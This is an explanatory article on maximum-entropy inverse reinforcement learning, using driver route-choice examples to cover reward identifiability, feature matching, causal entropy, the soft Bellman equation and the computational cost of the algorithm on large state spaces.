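# Inferring human preferences with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and the cost of discretising the state space

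## Inferring a reward from behaviour: the basic ideas

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer writes down a numerical reward and a computer finds, usually by trial and error, the behaviour that collects the most of it. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from recorded behaviour, such as GPS traces.

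Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is one method for inferring a reward from behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced it and tested it on the routes of taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The method looks for a reward that makes the recorded behaviour likely, so it can handle a driver who sometimes takes a poor route. In its original form, it needs a list of every situation the person could be in. A road map provides this list with little extra work. When position and speed vary continuously, we have to divide them into cells first, and the number of cells quickly becomes unmanageable. The example of one driver's commute introduces the ideas behind both points.

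### One driver, three routes

A Markov decision process models sequential choice using states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. In Ziebart and colleagues' model of route choice, the state is the road segment the car is on, and the action is the turn at the end of it. The destination is an absorbing state, so the trip ends when the car arrives and the reward is zero from then on.

Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. On a road map they are trivial, since a left turn puts the car on the street to the left. They matter when an action can have more than one outcome. For example, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used a simulated grid on which 30% of attempted moves failed and produced a random move instead. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on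 the present state and action. If something from earlier in the trip matters, such as how much fuel is left, it has to be part of the state.

A trajectory is any possible sequence of states and actions. Here it is a route, whether or not anyone has driven it. A demonstration is a trajectory that someone drove and a device recorded. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

The reward function attaches a number to each state or action, and the sum of those numbers along a route says how good the route is for the driver. Driving to work is mostly a matter of costs, which are negative rewards. Learning a separate number for every street in a city would take far too much data, so the usual move is to describe each state $s$ and action $a$ by a few measured properties, called features, and to make the reward a weighted sum of them:

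$$R(s,a) = \theta_1 f_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_k f_k(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s,a)$$

The weights $\theta$ are what the driver cares about and how much. Adding up along a route gives $\theta \cdot f_{\text{route}}$, where $f_{\text{route}}$ holds the feature counts, the totals of each feature over the whole trip. The order of the streets drops out. Suppose the driver has three ways to work, and only minutes and turns count:

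| Route | Minutes | Turns | Reward if a turn is as bad as 2 minutes | Reward if a turn is as bad as half a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 20 | 2 | −24 | −21 |
| Main road | 17 | 5 | −27 | −19.5 |
| Back streets | 14 | 8 | −30 | −18 |

A driver who hates turning should take the motorway, and one who hardly minds should take the back streets.

### From reward to behaviour, and back

Going from the reward to the best behaviour is planning. With three routes one reads the answer off the table. In a real city the number of routes grows exponentially with their length, and a planner works backwards from the destination instead, using the equation that Richard Bellman published in the 1950s:

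$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the most reward the driver can expect from state $s$ onwards. It equals the reward of the best next action plus the average value of the possible next states $s'$, weighted by their probability. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Discounting is necessary to keep the sum finite when a task has no natural end, but it is optional for a trip to work, which ends on arrival.

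The inverse problem keeps the states, actions and transitions, removes the reward and adds demonstrations. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define the task as finding the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. This is related to revealed preference in economics, the inference of tastes from purchases. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that work on eliciting preferences typically looks at single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning looks at long chains of them. A single decision can be misleading on its own. For example, a driver who turns onto a slow, congested street seems to like congestion until one sees that the street leads to a motorway ramp.

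The idea of inferring a reward from behaviour is older than the term "inverse reinforcement learning". Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the control-theory branch to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 studied the inverse problem for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Engineers call this inverse optimal control, a term Bagnell (2015) prefers in *An Invitation to Imitation*. Economists developed the idea separately. In 1987 John Rust, co-author of the 2026 survey, extended Daniel McFadden's statistical model of one-off choices to choices that unfold over time. This let economists estimate preferences from a series of decisions, which they call structural estimation. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, and two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised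 all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and offered three algorithms for extracting one. According to Rawat and Rust, economics and computer science have since converged on similar mathematics, but economists mostly want to predict the effects of untried policies, while computer scientists mostly want to train machines.

### Why infer a reward at all

People can often show what they want more easily than they can write it down. Abbeel and Ng list what a driver on a highway trades off: following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Although both could drive, they didn't believe they could confidently specify how much weight to give each. Stating the goal in English doesn't solve the problem. They remark that the "true" reward might be the driver's personal happiness, but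 that the practical problem is to express happiness as a function of the states. Engineers instead adjust a hand-written reward until the machine behaves acceptably. Demonstrations replace much of this adjustment, but someone still has to choose the features.

The other common argument is that a reward carries over to new situations and copied actions do not. A program that replays the driver's turns can reach only one workplace from one house, but weights on minutes and turns can rank the routes to any address. Ziebart and colleagues rely on this when they assume that a driver's weights do not depend on the destination. This lets them learn one set of weights from trips to many places. Abbeel and Ng object to copying a trajectory on a highway because the traffic is different every time. One baseline in their grid experiments repeated the expert's action in any state where it had seen the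 expert and moved at random elsewhere. Arora and Doshi add that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy unusable while the reward still applies.

Abbeel and Ng call it a presupposition of the field that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". "Presupposition" seems the right word, because a reward transfers well if it is the right one, and a driver's behaviour on one route may not show whether it is.

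Economists are interested in the reward itself. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes, which have long been among the highest in the world and have varied so little that economists cannot predict the effect of a cut from past data alone. Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. They concluded that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Judging whether people would be better off requires their preferences as well as a forecast of which cars they would buy, so that conclusion depends on how accurately the preferences were inferred.

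### Why there is no unique answer

Suppose the driver takes the motorway every morning. Which weights explain that?

Weights of zero on both minutes and turns are consistent with choosing the motorway, because every route then scores 0 and the motorway is as good as any other. This reward makes every possible behaviour optimal, so it explains all drivers equally well and can't be used to distinguish between them.

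Many rewards fit the driver's choices even after we exclude the zero reward. Suppose each minute carries a penalty of 1 and each turn a penalty of $c$. The motorway is at least as good as the back streets when $20 + 2c \le 14 + 8c$, that is, when $c \ge 1$, and the comparison with the main road gives the same threshold. Any value of $c$ from 1 upwards therefore fits the record perfectly. Multiplying both penalties by ten also leaves the best route unchanged, but this ambiguity doesn't matter for choosing routes. The range of $c$ does matter, because two values that fit the record can favour different routes on a new trip. Suppose the new choice is between 12 minutes with 6 turns and 18 minutes with 3 turns. At $c = 1.5$ the total penalties are 21 and 22.5, so the driver should take the faster route. At $c = 10$ they are 72 and 48, so the driver should take the slower one.

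Observing more mornings on the same commute would not determine $c$. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch restated a point they credit to Russell's 1998 paper, that the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour. A different trip can narrow the range. If we assume the driver chooses the best route each time, and the driver takes the 12-minute route, then $c$ is at most 2 and so lies between 1 and 2. This example has only two weights to find, and the ambiguity is much worse if the reward may take any value for every state and action. Rawat and Rust show that rewards that explain the same behaviour equally well can lead to different predictions once the transition probabilities change.

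Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by preferring the reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward, which gives no margin, but it is a convention and adds no evidence about the driver. Abbeel and Ng use a version that limits the sum of the squared weights. Applied to the motorway commuter and the two other routes, it produces a reward under which the commuter dislikes turns and enjoys the extra minutes in the car, because those tastes give the motorway the widest margin over the other routes.

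### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get good behaviour without deciding which reward is right. Their observation is that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected reward of a policy depends only on its expected feature counts. Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's average counts and $\mu$ for the learner's (discounted, if the task calls for it). The gap between their expected rewards is

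$$|\theta \cdot \mu - \theta \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|\theta\| \, \|\mu - \mu_E\|$$

where the double bars denote length. If the weights have length at most 1 and the learner's counts lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, the learner's expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. This holds for every such $\theta$ at once, so the learner never has to know the true one. Over many mornings, let the driver average 17 minutes and 5 turns. A learner with the same averages pays $17 + 5c$ a trip, exactly as the driver does, whatever $c$ may be.

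To find such a learner, the algorithm builds a collection of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin, plans the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the widest margin falls to $\epsilon$ or below. No single policy has to match the expert, but a mixture of them will come close. The learner follows the mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start of each trip and keeping to it until the end. A learner who takes the motorway on half the mornings and the back streets on the other half averages 17 minutes and 5 turns.

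Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds this takes has a bound that depends on the number of features $k$, the discount factor and the precision $\epsilon$, and not on the number of states. The same is true of the demonstrations. To succeed with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

of them, so doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles the requirement, and a bigger map leaves it alone. The computation gets no such relief. Every round contains a complete planning problem, an inner loop that the computer must run again whenever the weights change, and in its plain form planning visits every state.

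The guarantee is about performance under rewards that are linear in the chosen features. If the driver also likes the view of the river and nobody measured views, a learner can match minutes and turns exactly and still choose routes the driver would enjoy less. Abbeel and Ng show that this loss grows at most in proportion to the part of the reward that the features miss. Matching the driver's performance also means doing no better under the driver's own reward, so if the driver has been picking bad routes out of habit, the learner's routes will be as bad on average. Abbeel and Ng also state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward.

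A further problem for predicting the driver, and the one Ziebart and colleagues started from, is that many policies produce the same feature counts. An average of 17 minutes and 5 turns fits a driver who always takes the main road, one who alternates between the motorway and the back streets, and one who spreads trips evenly over all three routes. These drivers do equally well under any weights on minutes and turns. But the probability that tomorrow's trip takes the main road is 1 for the first, 0 for the second and one third for the third, and feature matching gives no grounds for choosing among the three policies. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most spread-out distribution over routes that matches the counts, which in this example is the even split.

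## Theory: how the maximum-entropy principle yields a reward

Of all the distributions over motorway, main road and back streets that average 17 minutes and 5 turns, the even split has the highest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities $P(\tau)$ over trajectories $\tau$, and with natural logarithms, it is

$$H(P) = -\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log P(\tau)$$

The entropy is 0 when one route is certain and $\log 3$, or about 1.10, when three routes are equally likely. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that when several distributions fit what we know, we should use the one with the highest entropy, since any other assumes a pattern for which we have no evidence. Ziebart and colleagues applied this rule to feature matching, and the algebra produces reward weights even though the rule itself does not involve rewards.

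### From averages to exponential weights

Let $\tilde f$ be the driver's average feature counts over all recorded trips. The task is to find the $P$ with the highest entropy that meets two conditions:

$$\sum_\tau P(\tau)\, f_\tau = \tilde f, \qquad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$$

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for optimising under conditions. The method attaches a price to each condition and adds the priced conditions to the quantity we want to maximise. With one price per feature, collected in $\theta$, and a price $\lambda$ for the sum of the probabilities, the total on an ordinary road map is

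$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) f_\tau - \tilde f\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big)$$

At the maximum, a small change in any single $P(\tau)$ leaves this total unchanged, so its derivative is zero:

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f_\tau + \lambda = 0$$

Hence $\log P(\tau)$ equals $\theta \cdot f_\tau$ plus a constant that is the same for every route. The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the constant and gives

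$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\tau)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(\theta\cdot f_{\tau'})$$

The exponent $\theta \cdot f_\tau$ is the reward of a route, so the Lagrange multipliers on the matching conditions are the reward weights. The partition function $Z$ is a sum over every possible route, so computing it on a real map takes a special algorithm. Routes with equal rewards get equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by $e$, about 2.72.

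The derivation requires only that predictions match the observed averages and otherwise be as spread out as possible. It assumes nothing about how drivers decide, so interpreting $\theta$ as the driver's preferences requires an additional assumption.

Prediction gives a better argument for the principle than intellectual modesty does. A forecast's log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. Under the exponential formula, the average log-loss is $\log Z(\theta) - \theta\cdot\tilde f$, which depends on the driver only through the observed averages $\tilde f$. In the commuting example, it is 1.10 for any driver who averages 17 minutes and 5 turns. By contrast, a forecast that gives the main road probability 1 has zero loss for a driver who always takes it and infinite loss for one who never does. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) state the general result in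 *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Among all forecasts, the maximum-entropy one has the smallest worst-case log-loss over all drivers who share the observed averages. This is a good reason to use the formula for prediction, but it would hold even if $\theta$ corresponded to nothing the driver cares about.

### Finding the weights

The multipliers still need values. One way to choose them is maximum likelihood, which picks the $\theta$ that makes the recorded trips as probable as possible. The average log-probability of the recorded trips is

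$$L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$$

The derivative of $\log Z$ is the average of $f_\tau$ under the model, because differentiating each term $\exp(\theta \cdot f_\tau)$ brings down a factor $f_\tau$ and dividing by $Z$ turns the terms back into probabilities. The gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase, is therefore

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, f_\tau$$

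The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. If the model's trips take longer on average than the driver's, following the gradient increases the penalty on each minute. Where the likelihood is highest, the gradient is zero and the average feature counts match, so maximising entropy subject to that match gives the same weights as maximising the likelihood of the exponential model.

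If every action has one certain outcome, gradient ascent on $L$ can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. The second derivative of $L$ is minus the covariance of the feature counts, so $L$ is concave. But more than one set of weights may reach the maximum. On each of the commuter's three routes, the minutes and turns add up to 22, so adding the same amount to both weights shifts every route's reward equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, weights of 0 and 0 produce the even split, and so do weights of −1 and −1. The maximum therefore gives a unique distribution here, but not a unique reward. To determine both weights, the minutes and turns have to vary independently across the available routes.

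### Three routes that do identify the weights

Suppose another driver has these options:

| Route | Minutes | Turns | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 50% |
| B | 22 | 0 | 40% |
| C | 25 | 2 | 10% |

The averages are 21.3 minutes and 1.2 turns. A computer would start from a guess, such as zero for both weights, which gives every route a probability of one third. The expected counts are then 22.33 minutes and 1.33 turns. The gradient is −1.03 for minutes and −0.13 for turns, so both weights should become negative. After a step of a tenth of the gradient, the probabilities are about 41%, 34% and 25%, which are already closer to the driver's, and repeating the step closes the remaining gap.

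With so few routes we can also solve for the weights directly. Dividing one route's probability by another's cancels $Z$, so the logarithm of the odds between two routes equals the difference in their rewards. Write $c_m$ for the cost of a minute and $c_t$ for the cost of a turn. A and C have the same number of turns and differ by 5 minutes:

$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 1.609 = 5\,c_m \quad\Rightarrow\quad c_m = 0.322$$

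A is 2 minutes faster than B and has 2 more turns:

$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.4} = 0.223 = 2\,c_m - 2\,c_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad c_t = 0.210$$

The ratio is 0.65, so one turn is as bad as about 39 seconds of driving. This estimate is fairly sensitive to small changes in the data. If 5 of every 100 trips had switched from A to B, the two routes would have been equally popular and the estimate would have been a full minute per turn.

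The size of the weights expresses how consistently the driver picks the best route. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the predicted share of route A from 50% to about 90%. A is still the best route, and a turn still counts the same as 39 seconds, because the trade-off between time and turning depends only on the ratio of the weights.

### A driver who always takes route A

Now suppose the driver takes A every day. The averages are 20 minutes and 2 turns, and no finite weights reproduce them. The exponential formula gives every route a positive probability, and B and C are both slower than A, so the expected time is always above 20 minutes and the gradient never reaches zero. With penalties of 1 per minute and 0.5 per turn, A has a probability of 73%. Multiplying both penalties by ten raises this to 99.995%, and increasing them further brings it closer to 100% without reaching it.

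The direction in which the weights grow is almost arbitrary as well. Any weights that penalise time, and penalise a turn less than a minute, will drive the probability of A towards 1 as we scale them up. A turn could be as bad as 59 extra seconds, or make no difference, or the driver could enjoy turning. The same ambiguity arises with a driver who always chooses the best route. The method therefore gets its trade-offs from imperfect choices. The 40% of trips by B and the 10% by C fixed the figure for a turn at 39 seconds, and every one of those trips was a mistake under the fitted weights.

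In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues cover this case by requiring, as a condition of their theorem, a distribution that gives every option some probability. They note that the result still holds if the averages only have to match within a small tolerance, which is sensible anyway because averages from a limited number of trips are uncertain. They also cite a result of Dudík and Schapire that allowing for this uncertainty amounts to subtracting from the likelihood a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights.

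The penalty produces finite weights for the driver who always takes A. With a tolerance of 0.1 on each average, the best weights are about −1.49 per minute and exactly zero per turn. But the zero comes from the penalty. We observed only that the driver prefers A, and a negative weight on minutes alone accounts for that with the smallest penalty.

### Choosing whole routes or single turns

The exponential formula divides probability among whole routes. Models published in 2007 by Ramachandran and Amir, and separately by Neu and Szepesvári, instead divide it among the actions available at each junction. In those models the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward of the best route that starts with that action.

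Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three paths of equal reward between the same two points. The whole-route formula gives each path a probability of one third. The junction-by-junction model gives one path 50% and the other two 25% each, because the driver first chooses between two equally good roads, one of which later forks into two paths that share its 50%. On the return trip the driver meets the forks in a different order, so the percentages change even though the paths are the same.

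This effect is called "label bias" in the literature on conditional random fields, which are statistical models for labelling sequences such as sentences. It can make a worse route the most probable one. If the two paths that share a road are each better than the third by 0.5 units of reward, the junction-by-junction model gives the shared road a probability of 62%, or 31% for each good path, and the worse path 38%. The whole-route formula gives each good path 38% and the worse path 23%. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues add in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that the likelihood of the junction-by-junction model can have several peaks, and that its best fit is not guaranteed to perform as well as the demonstrator.

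A drawback of having whole routes compete is that the forecast depends on what counts as a separate route. If two of the three equal paths differ only in which side of a small square they pass, a driver may well think of them as one. In that case, giving 50% to the distinct path and 25% to each of the other two is a better forecast than an equal split.

The inferred reward is just as sensitive to how routes are listed. If the map lists two lanes along route A as separate road segments, and the driver uses them equally often, routes A, B and C become four routes with shares of 25%, 25%, 40% and 10%. The same log-odds calculation then gives a penalty of 0.183 per minute and 0.418 per turn, so a turn is equivalent to 2 minutes and 17 seconds of travel time instead of 39 seconds, even though the driver's behaviour hasn't changed. A junction-by-junction model in which the driver chooses the road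 before the lane would still give 39 seconds. Ziebart and colleagues are right that equal rewards should mean equal probabilities, but how well that principle works depends on how the routes are listed.

### When the outcome of an action is uncertain

So far, every action has had a certain outcome. Now suppose the driver, whose reward falls by 0.322 per minute of travel, must choose between a bypass that always takes 25 minutes and a road over a level crossing. The crossing road takes 20 minutes if the gates are open and 60 if a goods train is coming. Both are equally likely, so it averages 40 minutes. A sensible driver will nearly always take the bypass.

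Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories is no longer appropriate, because a trajectory now contains chance events as well as choices. Its entropy is the sum of the driver's unpredictability and the world's. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximising this sum creates a bias towards actions with uncertain outcomes. The crossing would get a bonus just because nobody knows whether the gates will be open.

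Ziebart and colleagues took a different approach in 2008. They imagined that chance had settled in advance what every action would lead to. Given such a settlement the world is deterministic and the exponential formula applies, so one can average the formula over all the settlements. That average is generally intractable. They therefore assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every settlement, which leaves

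$$P(\tau) \approx \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\tau)}{Z(\theta)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$$

For the level crossing this approximation fails badly. At 0.322 per minute, 5 extra minutes divide a route's weight by 5. If the 20-minute trip has a weight of 1, the bypass has a weight of 0.2. Multiplying by the chance that the crossing is open gives the open crossing a weight of 0.5, and the closed crossing has a weight of almost zero. The formula therefore gives a 71% probability that the driver takes the crossing, although that road is 15 minutes slower on average. It also gives a 71% probability that the driver finds the gates open, but even a driver who always took the crossing would find them open on only half of all trips.

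Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probabilities into the exponent. The formula then subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of a lucky trajectory, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability of the luck. Here the penalty is 0.69, while the 5 minutes saved add 1.61, so the formula treats the driver as if they could choose to have the gate open by accepting the penalty. Gleave and Toyer's example has a sure path to a reward of 1 and a shortcut that leads half the time to the same reward and half the time to −100. If later rewards are discounted strongly enough, the formula favours the shortcut.

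The error does not affect the Pittsburgh road model because that model has no random transitions. Snoswell and colleagues call the 2008 argument for random transitions heuristic and give the formula a proper derivation. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to measure how far a distribution over trajectories departs from the one that the transition probabilities alone would produce. The 2008 formula is the distribution with the smallest divergence that still matches the feature counts. The derivation justifies the formula mathematically but does not change it, so the crossing still gets 71%. This is because the minimisation may change any probability in the trajectory, including the chance that the gates are open, which a driver cannot control.

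### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman equation

The repair is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values and to spread out only the choices. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, a doctoral thesis, developed this idea alongside the 2010 conference paper with Bagnell and Dey. The quantity to maximise is the causal entropy,

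$$H(A\,\|\,S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. If the task discounts later rewards, it discounts later terms of this sum in the same way. Each term depends only on what the driver knows at that moment. The driver approaching the junction knows how often the gates are closed, but not whether they are closed today. The 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues criticises the 2008 treatment on exactly this point, because it handles future states as if they were information available beforehand.

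The two models differ by one condition. If we also require the transitions in Snoswell and colleagues' minimisation to keep their true probabilities, the transition terms in the divergence cancel. This leaves minus the causal entropy, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the causal entropy.

Solving the problem with Lagrange multipliers, as before, gives a policy in place of a single formula for whole trajectories:

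$$Q(s,a) = \theta\cdot f(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

This is the soft Bellman equation. $Q(s,a)$ is the bracketed quantity in Bellman's original, and the only change is that $V(s)$ uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over actions instead of the maximum. An earlier version of the recursion, in the paper on human behaviour modelling by Ziebart and colleagues, has the partition function of the next state where the 2010 theorem correctly has its logarithm.

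At the level crossing, we now take the average inside the exponent. The crossing road has a value of $-0.322 \times 40$ and the bypass $-0.322 \times 25$. The 15-minute difference makes the odds $5^3$, or 125 to 1, in favour of the bypass, so the driver tries the crossing on about 0.8% of trips.

The choice of model also changes what we would infer about this driver. Suppose we record trips from someone who behaves this way and fit the 2008 formula to them, with minutes as the only feature. The estimated penalty is about 0.05 per minute instead of 0.322, and the fitted model still gives the bypass a probability of only 58%. No other value can raise that probability, since a larger penalty makes the lucky 20-minute trip more attractive and a smaller one makes the 60-minute trip less of a deterrent.

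Where nothing is random, the soft Bellman equation leads back to the original formula. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its turns, and therefore the exponential of the sum of $Q - V$ along the way. Without discounting, each $Q$ is a reward plus the next state's $V$. That $V$ cancels against the following term, and only the total reward minus the value of the starting point survives:

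$$P(\tau) = \exp\big(\theta\cdot f_\tau - V(s_0)\big)$$

So $Z$ is $\exp V(s_0)$. For the driver with routes A, B and C, the best route has a reward of −6.86, and an ordinary planner would give the starting point that value. The soft value is −6.17, which is higher because the driver has alternatives. The difference is equivalent to about 2 minutes of driving. The same effect produces the even split over the three equal paths. A road that later forks into two equally good paths has a soft value $\log 2$ higher than a road that leads to only one such path, so the odds of taking it at the junction are exactly 2 to 1.

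The gradient is still the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones, with the expectation now taken under the soft policy. Gleave and Toyer prove that following it also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions, provided there are enough demonstrations for chance events to occur in them at close to their true rates. They warn that the entropy problem is not convex in general when written in terms of the policy, because a trajectory's probability is a product of many action probabilities. But the search is over the weights $\theta$, and that problem is convex. For any fixed policy, the quantity to minimise is affine in $\theta$. The maximum over policies is therefore convex, so any local minimum is also a global one.

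The likelihood view also allows a reward that is not a weighted sum of features, such as the output of a neural network. The entropy argument then no longer applies, because there are no feature counts to match, but Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice. For the linear case, they write that the resemblance between the soft and ordinary Bellman equations "somewhat" justifies interpreting the multipliers as weights of a reward function.

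The soft Bellman equation averages over outcomes, so it assumes that a certain 40 minutes and an even chance of 20 or 60 are equally good. Many people would prefer the certain 40. If a driver dislikes uncertainty and tries the crossing on only one trip in a thousand, the model cannot represent that dislike using minutes alone. It fits the behaviour with a penalty of 0.46 per minute, which makes the driver appear to be in more of a hurry than the one who took the crossing eight times as often.

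## Theory: the algorithm on a finite set of states and its cost

Each gradient step requires the feature counts predicted by the current weights. With three routes, we could list them and average their feature counts. But on a street grid of 20 by 20 blocks, a driver who only heads north or east can choose among about 138 billion routes between opposite corners. Those routes share 840 stretches of street, and any two routes that meet at a junction have the same ways of continuing from there. The standard algorithm therefore adds up the continuations once per junction, in a backward pass from the destination. It then converts the totals into a probability for each turn and uses those probabilities in a forward pass from the start to compute the feature counts.

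### A four-node graph by hand

Suppose a driver at A can reach the goal through B, through C, or through B and then C:

| Street | Reward | Weight (exponential of the reward) | Expected uses per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 0.368 | 0.767 |
| A to C | −2 | 0.135 | 0.233 |
| B to goal | −1 | 0.368 | 0.384 |
| B to C | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.384 |
| C to goal | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.616 |

The last column is what we want to compute. The backward pass finds $Z(s)$, the total weight of all routes from $s$ to the goal. At the goal $Z$ is 1, because there is nothing left to drive. Everywhere else

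$$Z(s) = \sum_{s'} e^{r(s,s')}\, Z(s')$$

where the sum runs over the junctions one street away and $r(s,s')$ is the reward of that street. Working back from the goal:

$$Z(C) = e^{-0.5} = 0.607$$

$$Z(B) = e^{-1} + e^{-0.5}\times 0.607 = 0.736$$

$$Z(A) = e^{-1}\times 0.736 + e^{-2}\times 0.607 = 0.353$$

$Z(A)$ is the partition function for this trip. The logarithms of the three numbers are the soft values $V$, so the recursion is the soft Bellman equation in another form. B has a higher total than C because B has two ways onward and C has one, even though the best route from B has a higher cost.

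The probability of a turn is its share of the total weight:

$$\pi(s'\mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,s')}\,Z(s')}{Z(s)}$$

From A, the turn towards B has weight $0.368 \times 0.736 = 0.271$ out of a total of 0.353, so the driver goes to B first with probability 0.77. From B, the two options are equally likely.

The forward pass starts with one trip at A and divides it at each junction. A share of 0.767 goes to B, and half of that continues to C. The remaining 0.233 goes directly from A to C, so the total reaching C is 0.616. The expected feature counts are the sum over all streets of each street's expected uses multiplied by its features.

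This graph is small enough that we can check the result by listing every route. The routes A–B–goal and A–B–C–goal both have reward −2, and A–C–goal has −2.5. Their weights are 0.135, 0.135 and 0.082, which add up to 0.353 as before, and their probabilities are 0.384, 0.384 and 0.233. The two routes through B have a combined probability of 0.77.

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) compute the expected uses of a street slightly differently. They multiply the total weight of all routes from the start to the street by the street's own weight and by the total weight of all routes from its far end to the goal, then divide by the partition function. For the street from B to C this gives $0.368 \times 0.607 \times 0.607 / 0.353$, again 0.384.

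### Streets with loops

The hand calculation worked because we could take the junctions in the order C, B, A. Real street networks contain loops, and *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) explains that loops create infinitely many possible paths and rule out any such order. One remedy is to set $Z$ to 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly apply the recursion to every junction at once. After $k$ of these sweeps, $Z(s)$ is the total weight of all routes from $s$ to the goal that use at most $k$ streets. In the four-node graph, $Z(A)$ is 0 after one sweep, 0.217 after two and 0.353 after three.

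Information therefore travels one road segment per sweep. If the shortest route from home to work has 300 segments, the value at home stays at zero for the first 299 sweeps. Barnes and colleagues (2023) note in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* that covering arbitrary destinations takes at least as many sweeps as the graph's diameter, the number of steps between its two most distant points.

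The numbers also become extremely small. A route of 500 streets with a reward of −1.5 each has a weight of $e^{-750}$, which a computer's standard number format rounds to zero. Implementations avoid this by storing $V$ instead of $Z$ and subtracting the largest exponent before they exponentiate.

### Counting the cost

One sweep does a multiplication and an addition for every allowed transition. Ziebart and colleagues' map of Pittsburgh has over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them, so a sweep takes about 900,000 multiplications and as many additions.

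A sweep of the road map takes little computation because the graph is sparse, with each segment leading to only a few others. When any action might lead to any state, Rawat and Rust say that a sweep takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions, because the computer has to average over all possible next states for each state and action. With 300,000 states and three actions in each, that is 270 billion steps, or 300,000 times as many as on the road map. At a billion steps a second, a sweep would take four and a half minutes, compared with about a millisecond on the road map.

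Instead of making repeated sweeps, one can evaluate a policy exactly by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. Economists often do this because sweeps converge slowly when the discount factor is close to 1. Without exploiting sparsity, solving the system requires of the order of $|S|^3$ operations, which for 300,000 states would take most of a year at the same speed. Sparse solvers are faster. Barnes and colleagues tried one for the forward pass on artificial street grids and found it faster than iteration up to about 10,000 nodes, with no benefit beyond that.

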